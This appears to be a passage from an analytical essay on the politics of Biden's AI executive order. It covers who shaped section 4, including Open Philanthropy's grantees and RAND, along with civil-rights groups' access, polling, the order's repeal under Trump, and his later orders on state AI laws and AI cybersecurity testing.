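Two weeks before the signing, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was about Congress and licensing proposals and did not mention the order, but it supplied most of the background to the later dispute over who had written section 4.

Open Philanthropy, a grant maker funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was at the center of the network. It had close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where charity does the most good. Many effective altruists give priority to preventing human extinction. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think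 tanks. One fellow came directly from OpenAI to work for Senator Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing system.

The larger sums went to research organizations:

| Recipient | Grants from Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|
| Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $55 million before its 2019 launch and $42 million in 2021 |
| OpenAI | $30 million in 2017 |
| RAND | $5.5 million for research on AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity, both in spring 2023 |
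| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million in late 2022 |

CNAS had also received several grants, including one in 2020 for Paul Scharre's work. Staff at CSET, CNAS and the Center for AI Safety were among those who welcomed the reports on large models, so their support was less independent than it might look from the number of organizations. Their support wasn't uniform, though, as Helen Toner of CSET and Tim Fist of CNAS both asked what the government would do with a bad report. CSET told Politico that it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research, and CNAS said it took no institutional positions.

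Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy also had links to Anthropic. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in the company in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy official, sat on its board. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that it was "misguided" to think the funders or their grantees wanted to make money. Moskovitz said he would put any returns from his investment back into philanthropy.

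The critics in the article were concerned about Congress's attention as well as the money. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the focus on extinction would lead lawmakers to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian said Congress might turn its attention to AI only once. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other risks.

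Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said his organization did not pursue particular policies or choose fellows for their belief in long-term risks. Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, but also that it valued ideological diversity. Supporters and critics agreed that the network grew partly because Washington had too few technical experts of its own.

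### RAND's part in the drafting

Politico's second article, by Brendan Bordelon in December 2023, dealt with the order directly. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarized it in a letter to RAND on 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico reported that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. Cruz also wrote that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had openly acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. RAND's spokesperson described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

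Cruz was attacking the order, so his summary deserves some caution. But RAND did not deny helping, and the disagreement was about how much of the order it had written. In his letter, Cruz did not attribute any specific sentence of the order to RAND.

After Biden left office, a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. This is compatible with what Matheny reportedly said in 2023, because RAND's staff could have helped without its chief executive taking part.

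The senior information scientist was apparently Jeff Alstott, who had worked in Biden's White House alongside Matheny. Cruz wrote that the order included all six policy recommendations from testimony that Alstott gave to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. If Cruz's count is right, the White House might have taken the ideas from Alstott, or Alstott might have known what officials were planning. Some of the proposals were also common in Washington by then. For example, seven companies had publicly promised in July to test their models and protect the weights.

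The order also left out licensing, the policy that RAND's leaders had promoted most visibly. In April 2023 Alstott sent a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, another group of policy organizations, saying that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff members. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal was unfinished. Matheny recommended licensing to a House committee and in the Washington Post. The absence of licensing shows that RAND could not simply write its preferences into the order, but it doesn't prove that RAND had little influence, because Biden had no power to create a general licensing system.

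It is normal for the government to ask RAND for help. Cruz himself noted in his letter that RAND operates a research center for the Department of Homeland Security. This case was unusual because it combined drafting work, recent grants from Open Philanthropy, and Matheny's position as one of the five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. RAND said it had reviewed that position for conflicts of interest and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". The White House could have eased much of the suspicion by publishing a list of the outside organizations that supplied text.

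### Cruz's letter and the Buchanan documents

Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail by 27 September 2024. He also asked for the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or advised federal officials about it, and for a list of federal grants and contracts related to AI or misinformation.

His accusations were much less careful. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, although its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He said the group had given RAND $16 million for work on the risks of advanced AI, but Politico had reported that $10 million of the roughly $15.5 million was for biosecurity. He also wrote that officials could monitor every company even considering an AI model, but Commerce expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds.

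Most of the letter was about censorship. Cruz described section 4 as a plan to control speech and linked it to RAND's earlier research on misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security. Nothing in section 4 gave an official the power to decide what Americans could say or read, though the order did ask for research on labeling AI-generated content and for voluntary safety standards. The reports it required were about training, security and dangerous abilities.

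The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) added records about Ben Buchanan, who had become Biden's special adviser on AI by the time of the order. They show that Matheny, then a White House official, had hired Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. Matheny held his White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, leaving more than a year before Biden signed the order. The records therefore concern how Buchanan entered the government and are not evidence about who drafted section 4.

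Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, which weakens one form of the accusation. A nonprofit, by contrast, paid the salaries of Horizon's fellows. The Examiner's main example of Buchanan's influence was the restriction of chip exports to China, a policy that Anthropic supported in 2025.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. This is a likely explanation here, though it would still mean that a rich donor's favored views were better represented in government than others.

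### The access that civil-rights groups had

Civil-rights groups had some access to the process. Fortune (2023) reported that Biden had questioned technology executives and civil-society advocates at several gatherings before the signing. According to Landers and Barr (2023), former President Barack Obama also helped with the order and contacted company leaders, advocates and academics. An aide said Obama had pressed the companies on bias and discrimination as well as national security.

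The groups can also point to parts of the order that match what they wanted. The minimum practices in section 10.1 came partly from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and Faiza Patel thought the order had drawn its principles "in large part" from it. From the text alone, the Blueprint's influence is easier to show than RAND's, because the order names the Blueprint.

But having one's ideas adopted is different from being asked to write a draft. The nine organizations that wrote to Biden in August 2023 had to make their case from outside, in a public letter, and the White House did not adopt their demand to make the whole Blueprint binding. If Politico's account is right, RAND's staff worked on the order's wording, out of public view. Julie Owono thought civil society and academics had helped the administration identify the risks, and that it should now give civil society a bigger part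 in developing the solutions.

The groups also had less money for this work. In late September 2023 the ACLU, Public Citizen, the Algorithmic Justice League and others held a briefing at the Capitol on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji, speaking about Congress, told Politico that this loose alliance could not match the funding or coordination of the Open Philanthropy network. The contest was more even in the White House, because Biden already had a civil-rights agenda and officials could work from the Blueprint.

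### Who benefited

Ben Horowitz criticized the order's approach to open-source software as regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the established companies it is supposed to control. He also told Axios that his own side was at fault for "not being in the conversation enough in the first round".

That admission explains part of his objection. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified to Congress and met dozens of lawmakers while many investors and start-up founders stayed away. Officials who hear from only one side may get a distorted account of an industry without being captured by it. Open-source software is also a poor example of capture, because the order's consultation on open models did not lead to restrictions.

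Raji had made the more convincing argument about licensing, two weeks before the order. She said that only some companies could cope with a licensing system, which would entrench existing monopolies. Levine replied that rules for frontier models would create costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources" and so help smaller rivals. Raji's point is stronger for licensing, since a newcomer would need permission before competing at the frontier. Levine's fits the order better, because the order did not require developers to get permission, and its general reporting threshold was so high that OpenAI and Anthropic were far more likely to have to report than a start-up.

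The companies with links to Open Philanthropy disagreed on licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

The large developers may also have benefited because Section 4.2 turned part of their own voluntary promises into law and added no safety standard that they might have failed. They could comply cheaply and tell customers that the government was watching. Myers West, who warned that companies were trying to set a "self-regulatory tone", feared weak rules for big companies, while Horowitz feared heavy rules for small ones. The reporting duty gives more support to Myers West, except for biological models, which had a much lower threshold.

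Nikolas Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, linked capture to the dispute over priorities in the collection by Newman and colleagues. He argued that if AI posed an existential risk, the government should limit access to powerful models and control them strictly, which would mean accepting a concentrated industry. But if the main danger was abuse of power, it should spread control among many developers. He praised the administration for prioritizing "present and foreseeable risks" and favoring openness. Unlike Horowitz, who expected the order to close the market, Guggenberger thought it would help keep the market open.

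A clearer case of company leaders influencing a president came in May 2026, when Trump postponed an order on AI and cybersecurity. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks had spoken to him between the previous night and that morning. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The calls do not prove what changed his mind, but they came immediately before a decision that suited opponents of regulation. Nobody has produced similar evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI used RAND to obtain a particular clause in Biden's order.

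### Whether the provisions were sound

RAND's involvement is a good reason to examine section 4 closely, but it doesn't show whether the section was right. Screening synthetic DNA would be just as useful if Open Philanthropy had paid for all of the drafting, and the computing threshold would have aged just as badly no matter who chose it.

Civil-rights groups also had an interest in OMB's safeguards, and some would gain influence from the duty to consult affected communities. Their interest is not a reason to oppose testing a benefits system before it can cut off someone's food assistance.

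Trump's administration had rejected Biden's approach, so the order Trump signed in June 2026 is a partial test of section 4. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's and that it aims to expand national-security oversight of the most advanced models. Trump made that oversight voluntary, however, so his order supports having officials look at these models early but not Biden's decision to compel the reports.

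## Calls for legislation, fears of growing regulation, and the repeal

Biden's order relied on agencies to write most of the rules and on Congress for money, and the next president could revoke it. Civil-rights groups, AI safety advocates and free-market groups all wanted Congress to legislate, but they wanted very different laws.

### What each group wanted from Congress

Bishop Garrison wrote in Just Security that the order's largest problem was that an executive order lacks the strength and resilience of legislation. He also doubted that agencies would carry it out smoothly, because their new chief AI officers might get into territorial disputes with offices that already oversaw the same programs.

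The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for a civil-rights law that would cover "unintentional, group based harms", protect privacy and let the public find out whether an AI system was safe. Covering unintentional harms matters because people harmed by biased software can rarely show that anyone meant to discriminate. Federal protection against unintentional discrimination rests partly on agency regulations, which are much easier to weaken than a clear statute. HUD, for example, proposed repealing its own in 2026.

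In Public Citizen's *Biden’s New Executive Order Is a Commendable First Step In Regulating AI*, the consumer group's president, Robert Weissman, said the White House's measures were "no substitute for agency regulation and legislative action". He had not yet reviewed the details, and he praised a duty on companies to test their products and a requirement to label AI-generated content, neither of which was in the order. Their absence strengthened his case for legislation.

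AI safety advocates wanted Congress to restrain developers. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its AI Safety Newsletter that voluntary commitments were "no substitute for binding legal requirements". These commitments included a new code of conduct from the G7, a group of seven large democracies. The Future of Life Institute had already asked Congress for a licensing system.

Free-market and trade groups mainly wanted Congress to restrain regulators. Thierer told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that the country needed a "national pro-innovation policy framework", modeled on Congress's approach to the internet in the 1990s. A year later NetChoice asked for a national privacy law that would override state laws.

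The Leadership Conference and NetChoice both wanted Congress to pass a privacy law. Civil-rights groups generally prefer a federal law that sets a minimum standard and lets states go further, while NetChoice wanted a single standard that states could not exceed. This disagreement helped to stop a federal privacy bill in 2022. It also explains how so many groups could call for legislation for years without getting closer to a law.

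### What voters told pollsters

The Center for AI Safety cited a poll sponsored by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates stricter rules for AI. The institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations* reports that 69% of voters supported the order and 15% opposed it. Support was 64% among Republicans and 65% among independents. The institute surveyed 1,132 registered voters through online panels and weighted the results to match the expected 2024 electorate.

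The institute gave a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points, which is small compared with the 54-point gap. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2.9 points, so the institute's figure probably allows for the weighting.

The wording of the questions matters more, because few respondents could have known much about the order beyond what the pollster told them. The newsletter cited the results only two days after the signing, as the British summit opened. The institute's press release paraphrases the questions, describing the order as one that "would manage the development of artificial intelligence". It also lists "testing requirements" among the most popular provisions, although the order did not require companies to test anything.

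Some of the answers combined two opinions. For example, 71% said that testing and monitoring large training runs was important and that the government should strengthen it, while 10% said such requirements put undue restrictions on companies. Neither answer fit voters who thought the requirements were about right. The poll is good evidence that voters liked the idea of government oversight of AI, but weak evidence of their views on section 4.2.

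A second poll, by the commercial firm Ipsos, had similar results. *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI* reports that more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported developing safety-testing standards. Similar majorities supported the order's civil-rights guidance, meant to keep AI from discriminating in housing and federal programs. The parties differed on increasing federal funding for AI research, which 60% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans supported.

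In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal the order, even though most Republicans in the institute's poll had approved of it. Polls like these measure which side people take, but not whether they care enough about the issue to vote on it.

### Thierer's prediction and Barrett's

On the day the order was signed, Adam Thierer predicted that it would lead to a great deal of regulation, even though it consisted mostly of studies and guidance. In the R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, he warned of "death by a thousand cuts". He feared that NIST's voluntary framework would harden into compulsory rules, that the FTC would take the order as an invitation to police the whole industry, and that purchasing officials would use contracts to dictate how companies built their products. He thought Congress's inaction would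 make each of these steps easier.

Andrew Ng said that government reporting requirements tend to become more burdensome over time. Other critics pointed to earlier examples, including the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970. The act required federal agencies to write a statement on the environmental effects of major projects, and by the 2010s an average statement took four and a half years to complete.

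That example is a limited guide to Biden's order. Environmental statements grew longer largely because opponents of a project could sue over anything they thought an agency had left out, so agencies tried to cover everything. Biden's order, like most executive orders, stated that it gave nobody a right to sue the government.

The order itself was a better example for the critics, because it turned part of the companies' voluntary promises into a legal duty within about three months.

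Zvi Mowshowitz thought slippery-slope warnings about regulation were usually right, and that this was the correct reason to worry about the order. But he replied that the order consisted almost entirely of requests for reports, and that if even a report was too dangerous to allow, the government could never respond to a new risk. He said the critics offered no alternative except doing nothing. He also thought a warning about this order was uninformative if it came from people who gave the same warning about every proposed rule.

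This reply is only a partial rebuttal, because Mowshowitz also expected the rules to grow and hoped they would. He thought the government would eventually have to impose costly safety requirements on the most capable models, or even prohibit some of them. He and Thierer disagreed mainly about how dangerous those models would be, which cannot be determined from the history of other regulations.

Paul Barrett wrote in Just Security that a president's instructions to agencies are "vulnerable to reversal by a successor" and lack the breadth and enforcement power of a well-written law. He wanted Congress to revive its proposals on online privacy, transparency for large technology companies and stronger tools for antitrust enforcers.

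Thierer and Barrett could both have been right, since regulation can grow under one president and disappear under the next. But Thierer's prediction could come true only if agencies turned guidance into binding rules before a hostile president took office.

### The first year

The agencies moved quickly. In the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), the administration said they had completed every action due in the first year on schedule. Researchers at Stanford checked earlier claims against public evidence, as Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* records:

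| Deadline | Requirements due that the White House said were complete | Requirements the researchers could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 21 | 11 (52%) |
| 180 days | 69 | 49 (71%) |

The gap does not mean that agencies missed their deadlines. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) found at least partial progress on eight more of the 21 early requirements. Some of the remaining uncertainty had good causes, such as the need to keep companies' reports on their models confidential. There was less excuse in other cases, such as a working group that the Department of Transportation claimed to have created but for which the researchers could not find independent evidence.

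Much of the finished work was advice or research. Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) lists the attorney general's report on criminal justice, guidance for federal contractors on hiring, and a program to record clinical errors involving AI. But the White House's list included three binding rules. One required healthcare providers to look for and reduce discrimination by software used to support decisions about patients, another required makers of certified health software to disclose more about their algorithms, and a third set standards for automated home valuations.

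Thierer could fairly count these as cuts, but the order did not cause them. Agencies had proposed all three before Biden signed it, under laws Congress had passed years earlier.

There were also signs of the growth he feared. Commerce proposed making the reports on large models quarterly, and in October 2024 OMB issued requirements for agencies buying AI. The clearest example was a rule Commerce published a week before Biden left office, which restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the rule used a computing threshold, as the order had. The order had required only a report, but the rule could require a company to get a license before sending its model's weights abroad. It exempted weights that anyone could download.

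Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before that date, Trump's Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

### The repeal

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which canceled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Trump gave no reason specific to AI, but described Biden's policies in general as "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical".

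The same list of revoked orders included two other losses for civil-rights groups. One was Biden's 2022 policing order, on which section 7.1 of the AI order had relied. The other was a February 2023 order on racial equity that had directed agencies to guard against algorithmic discrimination.

The White House gave its reasons for the repeal three days later, when Trump signed a second order on AI. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) said that Biden had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". It also said that Biden's order had put burdensome requirements on companies that develop and deploy AI, and that AI systems had to be free from "engineered social agendas".

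The first complaint greatly overstates the order's reporting duties, which did not apply to companies that only used AI. The White House's description was closer to what Thierer thought the order might become than to the order itself. The remark about social agendas has more basis, because Biden had made equity an aim of federal AI policy.

Revoking the order did not cancel everything agencies had done under it. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) told officials to review those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American dominance in AI. It gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memoranda on federal AI. A law firm's alert, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), called the fate of many projects uncertain and noted that Trump had left in place two orders from Biden's last weeks, on AI data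 centers and cybersecurity.

### What outlasted the order

The review left a mixed result:

| Work done under the order | What happened after January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports on the largest models | The requirement ended, and Commerce did not finish its permanent rule |
| OMB's safeguards for agencies' use of AI | OMB kept testing and monitoring but dropped separate duties on equity |
| Shared computing for researchers | The pilot program continued |
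| NIST's guidance on AI risks | It stayed available, but the administration called for changes |
| Synthetic DNA screening | Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework |
| Guidance on tenant screening | HUD rescinded whatever conflicted with its new priorities |
| National-security memorandum | It stayed in force until June 2026 |

OMB's safeguards were the most important measures to survive the repeal. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found the revised safeguards largely in line with the originals. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology was more cautious, telling FedScoop that the guidance kept the core requirements "on paper" but that it "remains to be seen how faithfully this guidance will be implemented".

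The AI Safety Institute also remained in place after the revocation, though the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It had begun testing new models before release under voluntary agreements with two leading developers. The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* explains that the institute's legal basis was separate from the order. The three binding rules on healthcare and home valuations did not depend on the order either, so the revocation did not cancel them.

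Trump's administration tended to keep work that helped researchers or agencies using AI, and to drop mandatory reports and separate duties on discrimination. So the civil-rights groups and the AI safety advocates each lost the part of the order they had valued most, although more of what the civil-rights groups valued survived.

### Which prediction fared better

Barrett's warning came true in less than 15 months. It was the safer prediction, because presidents often revoke their predecessors' orders and a presidential election was a year away. He also warned only that the order was vulnerable, without predicting when it would be revoked. If anything, the repeal was less complete than he had suggested, since OMB kept many of Biden's safeguards under a new name.

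Thierer's prediction remains largely untested, because a fair test would have needed several more years under a president who supported the order. The export rule and the quarterly reports fit the prediction, but in 2024 the Commerce Department studied open-weight models and recommended no restrictions, and DHS never made its safety guidelines for infrastructure mandatory.

Warnings like Thierer's may have contributed to the repeal. If critics helped persuade Trump to revoke the order before it could grow, its failure to grow does not show whether they were right. Citing the repeal as proof of the danger assumes that the order would have grown, which is what Thierer had to prove.

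Thierer had warned against using federal purchasing to impose political preferences on technology. That fear came true under Trump, who in July 2025 told agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Federal contracts had become a way to influence how companies trained their models, though for nearly the opposite purpose from the one conservatives had feared under Biden.

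### The 2025 order against state AI laws

With Biden's order repealed and no general AI law from Congress, the dispute moved to the states. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that let the attorney general sue states over AI laws his administration considered too burdensome. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (2025), states could also lose federal funds.

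Eight civil-rights organizations objected to Trump's order in a joint statement published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Two of them, the NAACP and the Leadership Conference, had praised Biden's order. Damon Hewitt called Trump's order "a virtual invitation to discrimination". The groups noted that it singled out state laws on algorithmic discrimination and threatened states' broadband funding.

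The civil-rights groups' main demand had not changed since 2023. Maya Wiley again called on Congress to pass strong federal protections, and said her coalition could never support a ban on local protections "while there are no federal safeguards to ...". Derrick Johnson of the NAACP said federal leadership should "raise the floor for civil rights". In 2023 the groups had hoped the federal government would lead, but now they were defending the states' right to act without it.

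The groups also paid more attention to the limits of executive orders once a president used one against them. In 2023 they urged Biden to use his authority as fully as he could. In 2025 they argued that only Congress could override state laws, "not the President’s whims". These positions are compatible, because Biden was mostly instructing federal agencies, which a president may do, while Trump was trying to stop states from enforcing their own laws.

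The statement also cited a poll in which 81% of voters agreed that "we shouldn’t force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". This wording is much more leading than anything in the AI Policy Institute's release. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote earlier that year to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill is better evidence.

Free-market groups moved in the other direction on presidential power. In 2023 Thierer had criticized Biden for acting "unilaterally" while Congress struggled to agree. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* also said that Congress had to act, but welcomed Trump's order in the meantime as a source of "partial guardrails on excessive state regulation". R Street still wanted less regulation, but it now saw the threat as coming from state legislatures, which a friendly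 president could help restrain.

### The 2026 order on AI and security

By the spring of 2026, AI models had become so good at finding software flaws that Trump's own administration wanted to examine the strongest models before release. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. Officials also considered making companies share their models with the government. The industry and others in the White House resisted both ideas.

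The public would probably have accepted AI safety requirements. *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order to Protect Americans* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a poll of 1,000 Americans by the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov, in which 82% wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety and 4% opposed it.

Under the order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), officials develop a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing.

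Trump's order is narrower than section 4.2 of Biden's because it concerns only cyberattacks and is voluntary. But it goes further on testing, since it lets officials test a model themselves if the developer agrees, whereas Biden's required companies to report the results of their own tests. Trump's order also selects models by what they can do rather than by how much computing power was used to train them, which avoids the main defect of Biden's threshold.

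NetChoice reacted in 2026 with a version of its 2023 argument, which had accused Biden of using his order to create back-door regulation. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, still celebrated the repeal of Biden's order and expected Trump to apply the new one lightly. But he feared that under future presidents the framework "will not remain voluntary".

NetChoice had in effect combined Thierer's prediction with Barrett's. A later president can revoke an order, as Barrett warned, but can also make it stricter. The ban on licensing in Trump's order offers little protection against stricter rules, since a later president could remove it. The need for authority from Congress to license AI models offers better protection.

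Companies could come under pressure even without a licensing system, because a developer that wants federal contracts may not feel free to refuse to take part in a voluntary process. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* questioned how voluntary the process would be, and compared the discretion it left to agencies with Biden's policy. Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute praised the rejection of licensing but saw hints of a growing government role in choosing "trusted partners". An analysis in Just Security argued that companies often accept voluntary regulation out of self-interest, and that this order might give both them and the White House more power.

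The Future of Life Institute thought the order was too weak. In a 2026 statement reported by the institute, its president, Anthony Aguirre, called for a compulsory review before release, with power for the government to block any system that posed "an unacceptable national security risk". He had also wanted binding controls in 2023, but the grounds were now narrower. He mentioned security, the economy and world stability but, unlike the institute's 2023 letter on licensing, not discrimination. He also did not say that developers should have to prove their systems safe.

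The change probably reflects whom he was trying to persuade. The 2023 letter went to members of Congress from both parties. In 2026 Aguirre was encouraging a president who had repealed an AI order partly because of its "social agendas", so an argument about discrimination would not have helped. But Trump, like Biden, could not have created the compulsory review on his own authority. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which wanted far less regulation than Aguirre did, complained more accurately that Congress was "the missing character in this drama".
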